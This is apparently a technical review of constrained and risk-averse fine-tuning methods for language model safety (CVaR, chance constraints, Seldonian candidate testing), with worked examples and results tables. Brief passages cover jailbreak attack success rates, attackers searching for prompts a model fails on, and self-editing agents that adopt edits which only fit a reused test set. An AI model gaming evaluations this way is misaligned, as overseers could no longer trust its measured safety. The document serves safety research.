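According to the theorem, if no reward exceeds R in absolute value and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and achieves at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. In the proof, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε scores less than R − λε, which is at most zero, while a policy within the limit supposedly scores at least zero.

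That last step holds only if rewards cannot be negative. If they can, a policy within the limit may score as little as −R, and λ has to be at least 2R/ε. With rewards between −10 and 10, a weight of 30 would guarantee only that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.67, when the maximum cost is 1. The theorem also covers only the best possible policy, which training may not find. But the bound is very cautious. In a convex problem, any λ above the correct multiplier removes the excess entirely, as with the fixed penalty in FCPO.

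Pandit and colleagues tested λ = 30. Their cost model then classed every response as safe, including responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. But many responses had low rewards, and they reported a significant drop in overall helpfulness. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe.

A moderate fixed weight seems to have reduced helpfulness little, if at all. People preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, with win rates of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness when ties count as half. On XSTest, they judged that CS-RLHF correctly answered 225 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 221 for Safe RLHF, so there was no sign of extra refusals. The new cost model may explain much of the improvement over Safe RLHF. Against SACPO, CS-RLHF's win rate for harmlessness was only 52%.

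The same paper does apply the penalty to single responses when the trained model is in use, through best-of-N selection with the score r − λ max(c − τ, 0). If at least one of the N responses is within the limit and λ is large enough, the cost of the returned response exceeds τ by at most ε. With N = 10, over 90% of the returned responses were safe, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF. The guarantee doesn't hold when none of the N responses is safe. If each response to a dangerous prompt has a 20% chance of being safe, a set of ten will include a safe one 89% of the time.

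### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share p of responses. One way to write it is:

CVaR_p(c) = min over t of t + E[max(c − t, 0)] / p

The best t is the threshold where the worst share begins. For the batch with one response at +50 and p = 5%, t is −1. The excess over t averages 0.51 across the batch, and −1 + 0.51/0.05 gives the 9.2 in the first table.

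Requiring CVaR_p(c) ≤ τ is demanding because it implies that the average cost is at most τ and that at most a share p of responses have costs above τ. Unlike a limit on that share alone, it also depends on how high those costs are.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, use CVaR as the training objective and set no limit. Their method, RA-RLHF, uses one reward and trains the model to raise the average reward of its worst outputs. In a batch of 100 with p = 5%, only the five lowest-scoring outputs affect the update, which makes each of them less likely and doesn't directly reinforce any good output. RA-RLHF therefore starts from a model fine-tuned on positive text, trains on full batches at first, and gradually narrows them to the worst outputs.

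The researchers tested RA-RLHF on GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which had to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. It beat ordinary RLHF, particularly on the most negative prompts, but some of the improvement came from continuations that didn't fit the text before them. One review called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off after "The acting". RA-RLHF continued it with "was fantastic and I loved", which scored 0.69 for sentiment, against −1.50 for ordinary RLHF, but contradicted the rest of the review.

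The right p depends on the use, since medical advice calls for more caution than creative writing. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one policy that takes p as an input, so a developer can change the level of caution without retraining. A second network predicts the threshold t for each prompt and each p. Setting p through the model's parameters worked more reliably than stating it in the prompt. The single policy performed nearly as well as policies trained for one value of p each. Most of the tests used a model with only 70 million parameters, but some used models of up to 8 billion.

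The objective computes CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. Suppose the 100 responses in the opening example answer 100 different prompts, and the model always gives the same answer to each. The worst answer to each prompt is then its only answer, so the average over prompts is −0.49 again. The method can reduce rare bad answers to a given prompt, but it can still neglect a rare prompt that reliably produces bad answers. Applying CVaR to the whole batch, as Chaudhary and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

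The theory behind the single policy shows that training approaches a point where small changes bring no further gain, though this may not be the best policy. It also bounds the error at values of p that training did not cover, assuming that the policy is close to the best one at the values training did cover and that the best achievable score changes smoothly between them.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

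Stochastic dominance compares entire distributions. A new policy is better in this sense if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at every quantile, so that its median response, its worst 5% and its worst 1% are all at least as safe. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, build a training method called RAD on this idea. Write Q(u) for the cost that a share u of responses do not exceed. RAD requires:

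∫ w(u) max(Q_ref(u) − Q_π(u), 0) du ≥ b

The margin b is the improvement the developer wants, and the weights w(u) set how much each quantile counts. Equal weights cover the whole distribution. A weight of 20 on the top 5% and zero elsewhere corresponds to CVaR. Other choices increase the weight smoothly towards the worst responses. RAD estimates the integral by sorting sampled costs from both policies and comparing them rank by rank, with some smoothing to give a usable gradient.

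The formula counts quantiles that improve but ignores those that get worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, and the new policy produces 99 responses at −11 and one at +50. The counted improvement is 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, so the policy meets a margin of 10 even though its worst response is far more harmful than before. With equal weights, the constraint is looser than a limit on the average, because any policy that lowers the average cost by 10 also passes. Putting all the weight on the worst 5% helps, but a policy can still pass with one disastrous response if the rest of that 5% improves enough.

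According to the paper, the guarantee holds only if the ignored part, called "reverse violations", disappears, and this part typically gets close to zero by the end of training. Limiting it directly would be safer.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B with b = 10. The reference model's average cost was about 0, so the researchers set Safe RLHF's cost limit to −10. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. For RAD, the figure was 97% with CVaR weights, 94–96% with smoothly rising weights, 92% with equal weights, and 88% with all the weight near a single quantile. The last two figures varied considerably between runs. The improvement therefore seems to come from emphasising the worst responses rather than from dominance itself.

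The CVaR version shows the trade-off most clearly, since its worst responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's but its average cost was higher. It also won fewer than half of the comparisons on reward, as did the single-quantile version and one of the smoothly weighted versions. The other three smoothly weighted versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data, the CVaR version had a small advantage in harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini preferred its response 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties.

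The cost model here learned only from pairs of responses, so its zero point can differ between prompts. These differences cancel when comparing two averages but not in a tail measure, because a prompt whose costs are all too high can fill the worst 5% with harmless responses. Limiting the worst outputs therefore requires a cost model whose scores are comparable across prompts.

### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

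A chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds τ:

P(c > τ) ≤ p

Cantelli constrained policy optimisation applies such a limit to simulated control tasks. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applies one to fine-tuning language models. Developers often want to teach a safe model a new task without making it less safe, but some of the new training data may be harmful.

Their method needs a set of prompts with safe stored responses. The cost of example i is the rise in the model's loss on the stored response:

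c_i = log π_ref(y_i|x_i) − log π(y_i|x_i)

With τ = 0.1, the probability of a stored response may fall by about 10% before the example counts as degraded. The constraint allows at most a fraction p of examples to degrade, and the main experiments use p = 0.05.

This share changes only in jumps, so it gives training no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each jump with a ramp:

g = average of max(1 + m(c_i − τ), 0) − p ≤ 0

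The ramp is never negative and is at least 1 whenever c_i exceeds τ, so its average is at least the share of degraded examples. Therefore, if g ≤ 0, the original constraint also holds. The slope m sets how closely the ramp follows the jump.

With their settings (m = 10 and τ = 0.1), the ramp simplifies to 10 × max(c_i, 0). The constraint then limits the average of max(c_i, 0), the rectified cost, to 0.005, much like RePO's penalty. This is stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. If the loss on every example rose by 0.006, the model would violate the constraint even though no example came near 0.1. The constraint also accounts for severity, since a rise of 0.5 on one example uses up the whole allowance for a set of 100.

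The paper also describes an exponential bound, which is smooth everywhere and gives more weight to the worst examples. But with the same m, τ and p, even an unchanged model would fail it, because the average of e^(−10 × 0.1) is 0.37. τ would have to be at least 0.3.

### Correcting the gradient

Let L be the loss on the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction −∇L. The method looks for the direction d closest to this one that satisfies:

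∇g · d ≤ −κg

If g is already at zero, the step may not increase it. If g is below zero, the step may use up some of the slack, and κ determines how much. The solution is:

d = −∇L − λ∇g, where λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

When the ordinary direction satisfies the condition, λ is zero and training continues as usual. Otherwise, the formula subtracts just enough of ∇g to satisfy the condition. It recomputes λ at every step, which avoids the lag that affects Safe RLHF.

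Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to one divided by the learning rate. The condition then requires the linear prediction of g after the step to be at or below zero. In the two-parameter example used for CPO, an ordinary step of (0.141, 0.141) would become (0.1, 0.141) with a slack of 0.1, and (−0.3, 0.141) with an excess of 0.3. PCPO takes the same steps. In theory, the model stays within the constraint throughout training if it starts there, the steps are tiny, and both g and its gradient are exact.

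None of these conditions fully holds in practice. Each step estimates g from only 10 safety examples. If the loss has risen on 5% of the examples, about 60% of batches will contain none of them. For those batches, the estimated g will be −0.05 and its gradient will be zero, so the step will not be corrected. If a batch does contain one, and its loss has risen by 0.1, the estimate jumps to +0.05. The paper suggests adding a buffer to the estimate of g so that corrections start earlier, but this cannot help when no loss in the batch has risen, because there is no gradient to follow. The experiments also used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step for each parameter, so the resulting step may not satisfy the condition exactly.

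### Fine-tuning on data that is half harmful

The experiments covered three models and three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Entesari and Fazlyab first fine-tuned each model on 5,000 safe responses to produce the reference model. They then trained it for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful prompts with harmful answers. They reused the 5,000 safe responses as the safety examples for the constraint.

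The next table gives the share of 700 new harmful prompts that led to a harmful response, according to a moderation classifier. SafeGrad adjusts task gradients that conflict with a safety gradient. AsFT penalises parameter changes that depart from the direction of the earlier safety training. After training, SafeLoRA removes changes that seem unrelated to safety.

| Model and task | Reference | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | AsFT | SafeLoRA | Chance constraint |
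|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0% | 54.6% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 36.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, AG News | 35.0% | 54.5% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 35.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 63.7% | 49.5% | 34.8% | 35.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6% | 67.0% | 60.4% | 52.9% | 53.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, AG News | 54.6% | 67.2% | 61.2% | 54.7% | 50.9% | 53.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 68.1% | 61.3% | 52.9% | 50.1% | 54.8% |
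| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6% | 91.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 79.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 78.6% | 91.5% | 85.0% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 89.4% | 82.4% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 79.4% |

The chance constraint kept harm within about one percentage point of the reference model in every row of the table, even though so much of the training data was harmful. On Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2, its harm rate rose only from 31.1% to 34.0% as the harmful share of the data went from 5% to 50%, while the rate for plain fine-tuning rose from 42.5% to 54.6%. Four other defences did worse, and two of them, Vaccine and Booster, left Qwen-3.5-4B more harmful than plain fine-tuning did on all three tasks.

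AsFT and SafeLoRA kept harm about as low, so the case for the chance constraint rests on what the model learned. On the two classification tasks, it was between 1.5 and 7 points less accurate than the best baseline. The differences on GSM8K were larger:

| GSM8K accuracy | Original model | Reference | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | AsFT | SafeLoRA | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
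| Qwen-3.5-4B | 28.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 13.8% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 38.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 31.7% | 23.5% | 25.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.5% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26.8% |

Among the methods that kept harm near the reference level, the chance constraint gave the highest maths accuracy. On Qwen-3.5-4B, however, its accuracy was still 37 points below that of plain fine-tuning and varied a lot between runs. Both Qwen models also ended up slightly worse at maths than before this training. The original models' scores look surprisingly low for models of this kind. The tests cut off answers at 256 tokens, which may have hidden some correct ones.

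More seriously, Llama still gave harmful answers to 78–79% of harmful prompts, because the constraint only stops the model from becoming worse than its reference. The first stage of training had made two of the references more harmful than the original models, raising the rate of harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama and from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B.

A safer reference helps, but the rate of harm can still rise well above the reference's during training. Entesari and Fazlyab repeated the test with references that had much lower rates of harm (42.6% for Llama, 22.4% for Qwen-3.5-9B and 20.4% for Qwen-3.5-4B), produced by another defence, Antibody. After training on GSM8K with the chance constraint, the rates were 54.3%, 34.1% and 34.7%. These were the lowest of any method on that task, but each was at least 11 points above its reference. On SST-2 the increases were between 17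 and 22 points, and Antibody's own second stage did better.

The most likely explanation is that the constraint measures losses only on stored responses, not on what the model writes. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so keeping that probability nearly constant places little direct limit on the rest of the model's output. The method works to the extent that protecting the stored responses also protects similar behaviour through shared parameters. Entesari and Fazlyab accept that these losses do not fully capture the safety of the Antibody references, and add that a safer reference may need a smaller τ.

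The experiments also leave the paper's main claim partly untested. No run used the same gradient correction with a limit on the average rise in loss, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from limiting the share of degraded examples. The experiments compare two ways of enforcing the chance constraint on Qwen-3.5-4B. On GSM8K, the harm rate was 30.3% with the gradient correction and 38.0% with an adjustable multiplier, but on SST-2 the two were almost equal. The correction roughly doubles the time per training step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds.

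Entesari and Fazlyab propose scoring the model's own responses with a reward model as the next step. That would tie the constraint much more closely to the harm it is meant to limit, but it would require sampling during training, which can easily miss rare failures. If one response in 1,000 is severely harmful, a batch of 100 responses will contain no severely harmful ones about 90% of the time.

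## Testing a candidate model before accepting it

After training, developers can treat the model as a candidate and accept it only if a test gives strong evidence that its average cost is at or below τ. The test can use thousands of responses, while a training batch may contain only a hundred or so. Any of the methods above could benefit from such a test. A multiplier that swings around its correct value can leave the final model slightly over the limit, and an offline method may never have measured the cost of the model's own responses.

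### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, set out a general scheme for such tests, which they named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Nobody knows a model's true average cost, only an estimate from data, so no algorithm can promise that every model it returns meets the limit. A Seldonian algorithm instead has to satisfy:

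P(the algorithm returns a model with E[c] > τ) ≤ δ

Here δ is the error rate the user will tolerate. The algorithm may also return no model, an outcome called "no solution found", which counts as safe. An algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the requirement, so a useful one must also find good models when the data allow it.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. A standard learning algorithm often produced treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never produced such a treatment, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

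### How HC-RLHF trains and tests a candidate

Chittepu and colleagues applied the framework to language models in HC-RLHF (2025), which has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a candidate model on the training set, under a limit stricter than τ.
3. Have the candidate write a response to each test prompt, and score the responses with the cost model.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If it is at or below τ, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

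The stricter limit in step 2 makes the candidate more likely to pass:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ, where K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_m/√m

B is the number of responses in a training batch and m is the number in the test. The factors t_B and t_m come from Student's t distribution, and both are about 1.3 when δ = 0.1. Chittepu and colleagues chose the weights 4 and 2 by experiment. With B = 128 and m = 4,000, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, training then has to bring the average cost about 2.5 below τ.

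Training enforces this limit with an adjustable multiplier, as in Safe RLHF. The standard deviation term also makes the penalty steeper for more harmful responses. With K = 0.5, an extra unit of cost counts twice as much in a response whose cost is two standard deviations above the average as in a response with average cost.

The bound in step 4 is:

U = c̄ + t_m s/√m

where c̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the test costs. (The paper's summary of the algorithm compares U with 0 even when τ is negative, which would be far too lenient. Its definition of the constraint shows that the comparison should be with τ.)

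### The same candidate with more or less data

Suppose the test costs have an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. The last column gives the chance that a candidate with a true average cost of −0.2 passes.

| Test responses | Margin added to the average | Upper bound U | Result | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | +0.45 | No solution found | 19% |
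| 1,000 | 0.20 | +0.003 | No solution found | 49% |
| 4,000 | 0.10 | −0.10 | Accepted | 89% |

The candidate is equally safe in all three rows, but the smaller tests provide too little evidence to confirm its safety. "No solution found" therefore does not mean that a candidate is unsafe.

A rule that rejects a candidate only when there is evidence of harm would accept most unsafe candidates if the test were small enough. With 100 responses, the lower confidence bound is −0.85, so the rule would accept this candidate. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated an updated model that was slightly worse than allowed on one of 32 groups of test cases. A rule that rejected the model only on evidence of harm released it in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required evidence of safety in every group, with a 5% error target,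 released it in 2.6%.

The t-based bound is exact only if the average cost is normally distributed, which is usually a good approximation for thousands of responses. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation but requires costs to have a fixed range. If costs lay between −20 and 20, the margin for 4,000 responses would be 0.68, and the candidate would fail. It would take about 46,000 responses for the candidate to pass. A cost model's raw scores have no fixed range, so developers would have to cap them, and a cap could hide severe harm.

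### Why the guarantee holds

HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model only if the candidate's true average cost is above τ but U, the 90% upper confidence bound on that average, is at or below τ. U would then be below the true average, which happens at most 10% of the time. "No solution found" never counts as an error, so the chance of returning an unsafe model is at most δ, which is 10% here.

The proof does not depend on how developers trained the candidate, so the same test would work for a model trained with DPO. But it requires that the test prompts had no influence on training. Otherwise, the candidate could learn to behave well on those prompts, and its average cost on them would be misleadingly low.

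The responses must also come from the candidate, because scoring stored responses would measure the cost of whichever model wrote them. Even an offline method therefore needs some sampling at this stage.

An unsafe candidate passes the test with probability at most δ, but the probability that an accepted model is unsafe can be much higher. Suppose δ is 0.1 and a developer trains 100 candidates whose true average costs are all just above τ, then tests each on new prompts. About 10 will pass, and all 10 will be unsafe.

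### Results against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both methods. The table shows how often HC-RLHF's responses won, tied or lost against Safe RLHF's, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They report a similar trend for the smallest model.

| Judged on | Llama-3.2-3B: win / tie / loss | Qwen2.5-3B: win / tie / loss |
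|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, safety prompts | 28% / 55% / 17% | 35% / 45% / 20% |
| Helpfulness, 100 test prompts | 55% / 15% / 30% | 57% / 14% / 29% |
| Harmlessness, 100 test prompts | 46% / 25% / 29% | 49% / 18% / 33% |

The lead in helpfulness is too large to attribute to chance, but the lead in harmlessness is less certain. If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen.

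Oddly, the method with the stricter limit, HC-RLHF, was also more helpful. The paper describes the constraint as the key difference between the methods, but they also used different training algorithms. HC-RLHF used REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, whereas Safe RLHF normally uses PPO. That may explain the gain in helpfulness. The final test cannot explain the gain because it only accepts or rejects a finished model.

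To check the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, resampling 1,000 training examples each time. No run returned an unsafe model. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a method with a true failure rate of 10% would have no failures in 30 runs about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% about 21% of the time. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model.

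In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B once per method at each of five limits, using 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. They then checked each model on a large held-out dataset.

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

One run per limit is too few to establish a failure rate for either method. The difference is most likely due to the margin built into HC-RLHF's training. Safe RLHF targets the limit itself, so a small error can produce a model that violates the limit. Training Safe RLHF with a limit 2 or 3 points stricter might have worked as well, and a developer could then run the same final test on that model.

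### What to use when no candidate passes

Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to a base model if the result is "no solution found". That result is safe by definition in the proof, but the base model may be unsafe, as Alpaca-7B was.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting limits relative to the existing model. Keeping that model automatically meets the limits, though it may not be very safe. Their test on real data suggests that developers might often have to keep the existing model. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and allowed accuracy on each digit to fall by at most 3 percentage points. With only 35 to 37 test examples per digit, every candidate failed, including those from a set of runs in which further training had improved average accuracy.

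Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, offer something between acceptance and rejection. Their method starts from a policy already known to be safe and puts a cap on this ratio:

π_new(y|x) / π_safe(y|x)

A low cap keeps the model close to the safe policy, and a high one lets it act almost like the new policy. The method chooses the cap by reweighting scored responses from the safe policy to estimate the cost of each possible blend. It starts at the safe end and raises the cap, stopping before the first blend whose estimated cost, plus a correction, exceeds the limit. Choosing the highest cap that looks safe would favour blends whose costs happen to be underestimated.

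The guarantee is weaker than a Seldonian one because it limits only the expected cost averaged over possible sets of calibration data. The probability that a run chooses a blend exceeding the limit may therefore be greater than δ. Prinster and colleagues tested the blending on active learning and the design of biological molecules. For long chat responses, the ratio can become very large, so capping it might keep the model close to the safe policy.

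### Trying again on the same test set

A developer whose candidate fails will probably change something and try again. If each new candidate is just over the limit and the results are independent, ten attempts with δ = 0.1 give a 65% chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated testing 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than allowed, with a 5% error rate per test. At least one candidate passed in 97.5% of trials.

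Dividing the error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. With only a few candidates, the division makes each test modestly stricter. In the example with 4,000 responses, planning for ten candidates lowers δ to 0.01 for each test and raises U from −0.10 to −0.02, so the candidate still passes. Planning for 100 raises U to +0.04, and the candidate fails. Another option is to fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each with the full δ, and stop at the first failure.

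Both corrections assume that earlier results do not shape later candidates. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that when they do, a test set stays reliable if the results reveal little about its data. Each bit of information revealed at most doubles the bound on the chance of a misleading result.

A developer could retry safely by fixing the number of attempts in advance, dividing δ between them, and preparing each new candidate using only the fact that the last one failed. If the developer also read the harmful responses and trained on similar prompts, the next candidate might do well on the test set without being safer elsewhere, so the developer would need new test prompts.

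Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that gives the analyst only indirect access to the test set. If the training and test averages are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the test average with random noise added. The analyst can then run a huge number of checks, provided that not too many of them reveal overfitting.

Repeated testing matters even more when software agents improve themselves without supervision. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small Qwen2.5 agents that repeatedly edited their own prompts and kept any edit that raised their score on the same 40 problems. The agents adopted 13 to 21 edits per run even when no real improvement was available.

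PACE compares the old and new versions on the same problems and counts only those that exactly one version solves. A running score starts at 1, rises by half when the new version wins and halves when it loses. PACE accepts the edit if the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A useless edit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that score, so PACE can stop testing as soon as an edit does. But the 5% applies to each edit, so PACE could still accept up to five of every 100 useless edits on average. The experiments measured accuracy on maths and science questions and did not measure safety.

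### When the cost model is wrong

HC-RLHF's guarantee concerns the average score from the cost model, and a larger test does nothing to correct errors in that score. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address this for limits on the share of unsafe responses. People label a small sample of the candidate's responses, and an automated judge labels both that sample and a much larger one. The small sample shows how often the judge flags unsafe responses (h) and how often it wrongly flags safe ones (f). If the true unsafe share were exactly at the limit p, the judge would flag:

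f + (h − f)p

With h = 90%, f = 10% and p = 5%, the flagged share is 14%. The candidate's flagged share must be clearly below 14%, because h and f are only estimates. With 10,000 responses from the judge and 500 human labels, 25 of them unsafe, the test at 95% confidence requires a flagged share below 11.7%, which corresponds to an unsafe share of about 2.2%.

In this example, ignoring the judge would be better. A test using only the 500 human labels would accept the candidate if fewer than 3.4% of the labelled responses were unsafe. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge helps. If 3% of a candidate's responses were truly unsafe, a judge with h = 90% would need to wrongly flag fewer than about 1.7% of safe responses to meet this condition. The cost models from the later rounds of Safe RLHF misclassified about 15% of responses overall, so they would probably far exceed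 that limit.

The researchers also tried their method on Alpaca-7B with the Safe RLHF data. It did better than using human labels alone when the judge was reliable, and kept the rate of wrong acceptances near its 5% target. They warn that its approximations may be poor when unsafe responses are very rare, and that people often disagree about what is safe. Developers must choose the judge using separate data, or the labelled sample becomes another reused test set.

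### Rare harm and a changed mix of prompts

HC-RLHF's test limits only the average harm, so it can miss rare severe harm. The RAD method of Chittepu and colleagues accounts for more than the average during training. For testing, *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) provides high-confidence bounds on the quantiles of the harm distribution.

An upper bound on the rate of harm is of little use when the harm is too rare for the test to detect. If none of 4,000 responses is severely harmful, we can be 90% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,700, but that still allows nearly 600 severely harmful responses per million.

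The proof also assumes that the prompts the model receives in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose 5% of test prompts are dangerous requests with an average cost of 5.5, and the rest have an average cost of −0.5. The overall average is −0.2, as in the example that passed with 4,000 responses. If dangerous requests rise above 8.3% of prompts, the same model's average cost exceeds the limit.

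Seldonian researchers Giguere, Metevier and colleagues had already addressed this problem for fairness. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022) presents their tests, which remain valid when the proportions of different groups change. The developer doesn't need data from the new setting but must know the new proportions exactly or within a range (*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, 2022). For a chat model, the developer would sort prompts into types and require the candidate to pass for every plausible mix.

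*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured the trade-off of reweighting on a system that answers only when it is confident enough. When 30% of queries were outside its scope, the system's precision fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries.

Reweighting by type also fails if the prompts within a type change. For example, users may learn to disguise dangerous requests, which raises both the number of those requests and the model's average cost on them. The developer cannot measure the increase in average cost with old test prompts and would need new prompts and new labels.

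## Do the limits hold on new prompts and under attack?

A limit on E[c] applies to the average cost over one mix of prompts, so an unchanged model can exceed the limit in use if the mix changes. Suppose a model's responses have an average cost of −1 on ordinary prompts and 2 on risky ones. If 10% of prompts are risky, the overall average is −0.7, which is below a limit of 0. If 40% are risky, it is 0.2. The model exceeds the limit when more than a third of prompts are risky. HC-RLHF's guarantee would also no longer hold, because it assumes that the mix stays fixed.

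A developer can prepare for a changed mix of prompts by reweighting the prompt types. New topics are harder to prepare for, because if users start asking about a kind of harm missing from the training data, the model's average cost on those prompts is unknown and the cost model may misjudge the responses.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to defend against, because an attacker can keep searching for prompts that work. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the results are independent, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one harmful response. A low average cost gives little protection against a prompt that an attacker chose because the model fails on it.

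In Girgis and colleagues' driving tests, the trained model broke its limits on new scenes. For harmful text, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. This rate can show whether safer behaviour carries over to new prompts, but not whether E[c] stayed below τ, because it is a different measure from the cost that training limited.

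### Constrained methods on seven safety tests

The most useful comparison of constrained methods is in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* by Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 27,000 training examples with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Each trained model then answered seven sets of harmful requests, one from PKU-SafeRLHF and six from outside that dataset. GPT-4 judged most of the responses, and SORRY-Bench's own classifier judged the responses to that benchmark.

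The table gives attack success rates on five of the seven tests, averaged over three runs. In each cell, the first figure is for Llama and the second for Qwen. BFPO trains a model on a ranking built from both safety and helpfulness. NSPO is Niu and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Limit on cost? | PKU-SafeRLHF | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 3.3% / 3.0% | 7.5% / 13.8% | 2.0% / 3.0% | 34.2% / 41.9% | 3.8% / 8.6% |
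| Safe RLHF | Yes | 6.5% / 3.9% | 41.3% / 32.3% | 16.3% / 25.0% | 44.8% / 38.0% | 13.7% / 15.2% |
| MoCAN | Yes | 3.4% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 17.8% | 2.7% / 2.0% | 36.5% / 41.3% | 4.6% / 8.6% |
| PeCAN | Yes | 3.2% / 3.6% | 8.8% / 18.5% | 2.3% / 5.7% | 12.8% / 45.4% | 3.5% / 8.7% |
| DPO on safety labels | No | 2.2% / 3.1% | 5.7% / 18.3% | 2.7% / 2.7% | 14.8% / 40.9% | 3.3% / 9.6% |
| BFPO | No | 1.9% / 1.4% | 4.2% / 11.3% | 2.7% / 1.3% | 29.7% / 34.3% | 7.2% / 5.8% |
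| NSPO | No | 2.2% / 0.5% | 0.2% / 0.5% | 1.3% / 0.7% | 16.8% / 19.5% | 1.0% / 0.8% |

Safe RLHF made both models more harmful on most of the tests. On held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the training dataset, Qwen's rate of harmful responses rose by less than one percentage point, but on JailbreakBench it rose from 3% to 25%. A developer who tested only on the held-out prompts would have missed most of the increase.

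This is weaker evidence against cost limits than it looks, because Safe RLHF also badly damaged the models' general ability. Qwen's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 74.8% to 44.6%, and Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 75.4% to 51.7%. The training run may have gone wrong, perhaps because its settings suited an older model.

The starting model's safety also matters. Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, which was not very safe, whereas Niu and colleagues began with models that already refused most harmful requests. Further training can reduce that safety, as it did when Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned on partly harmful data. A limit on the average cost may even encourage some of this loss if the starting model's average cost is well below τ, as in the earlier example with three responses.

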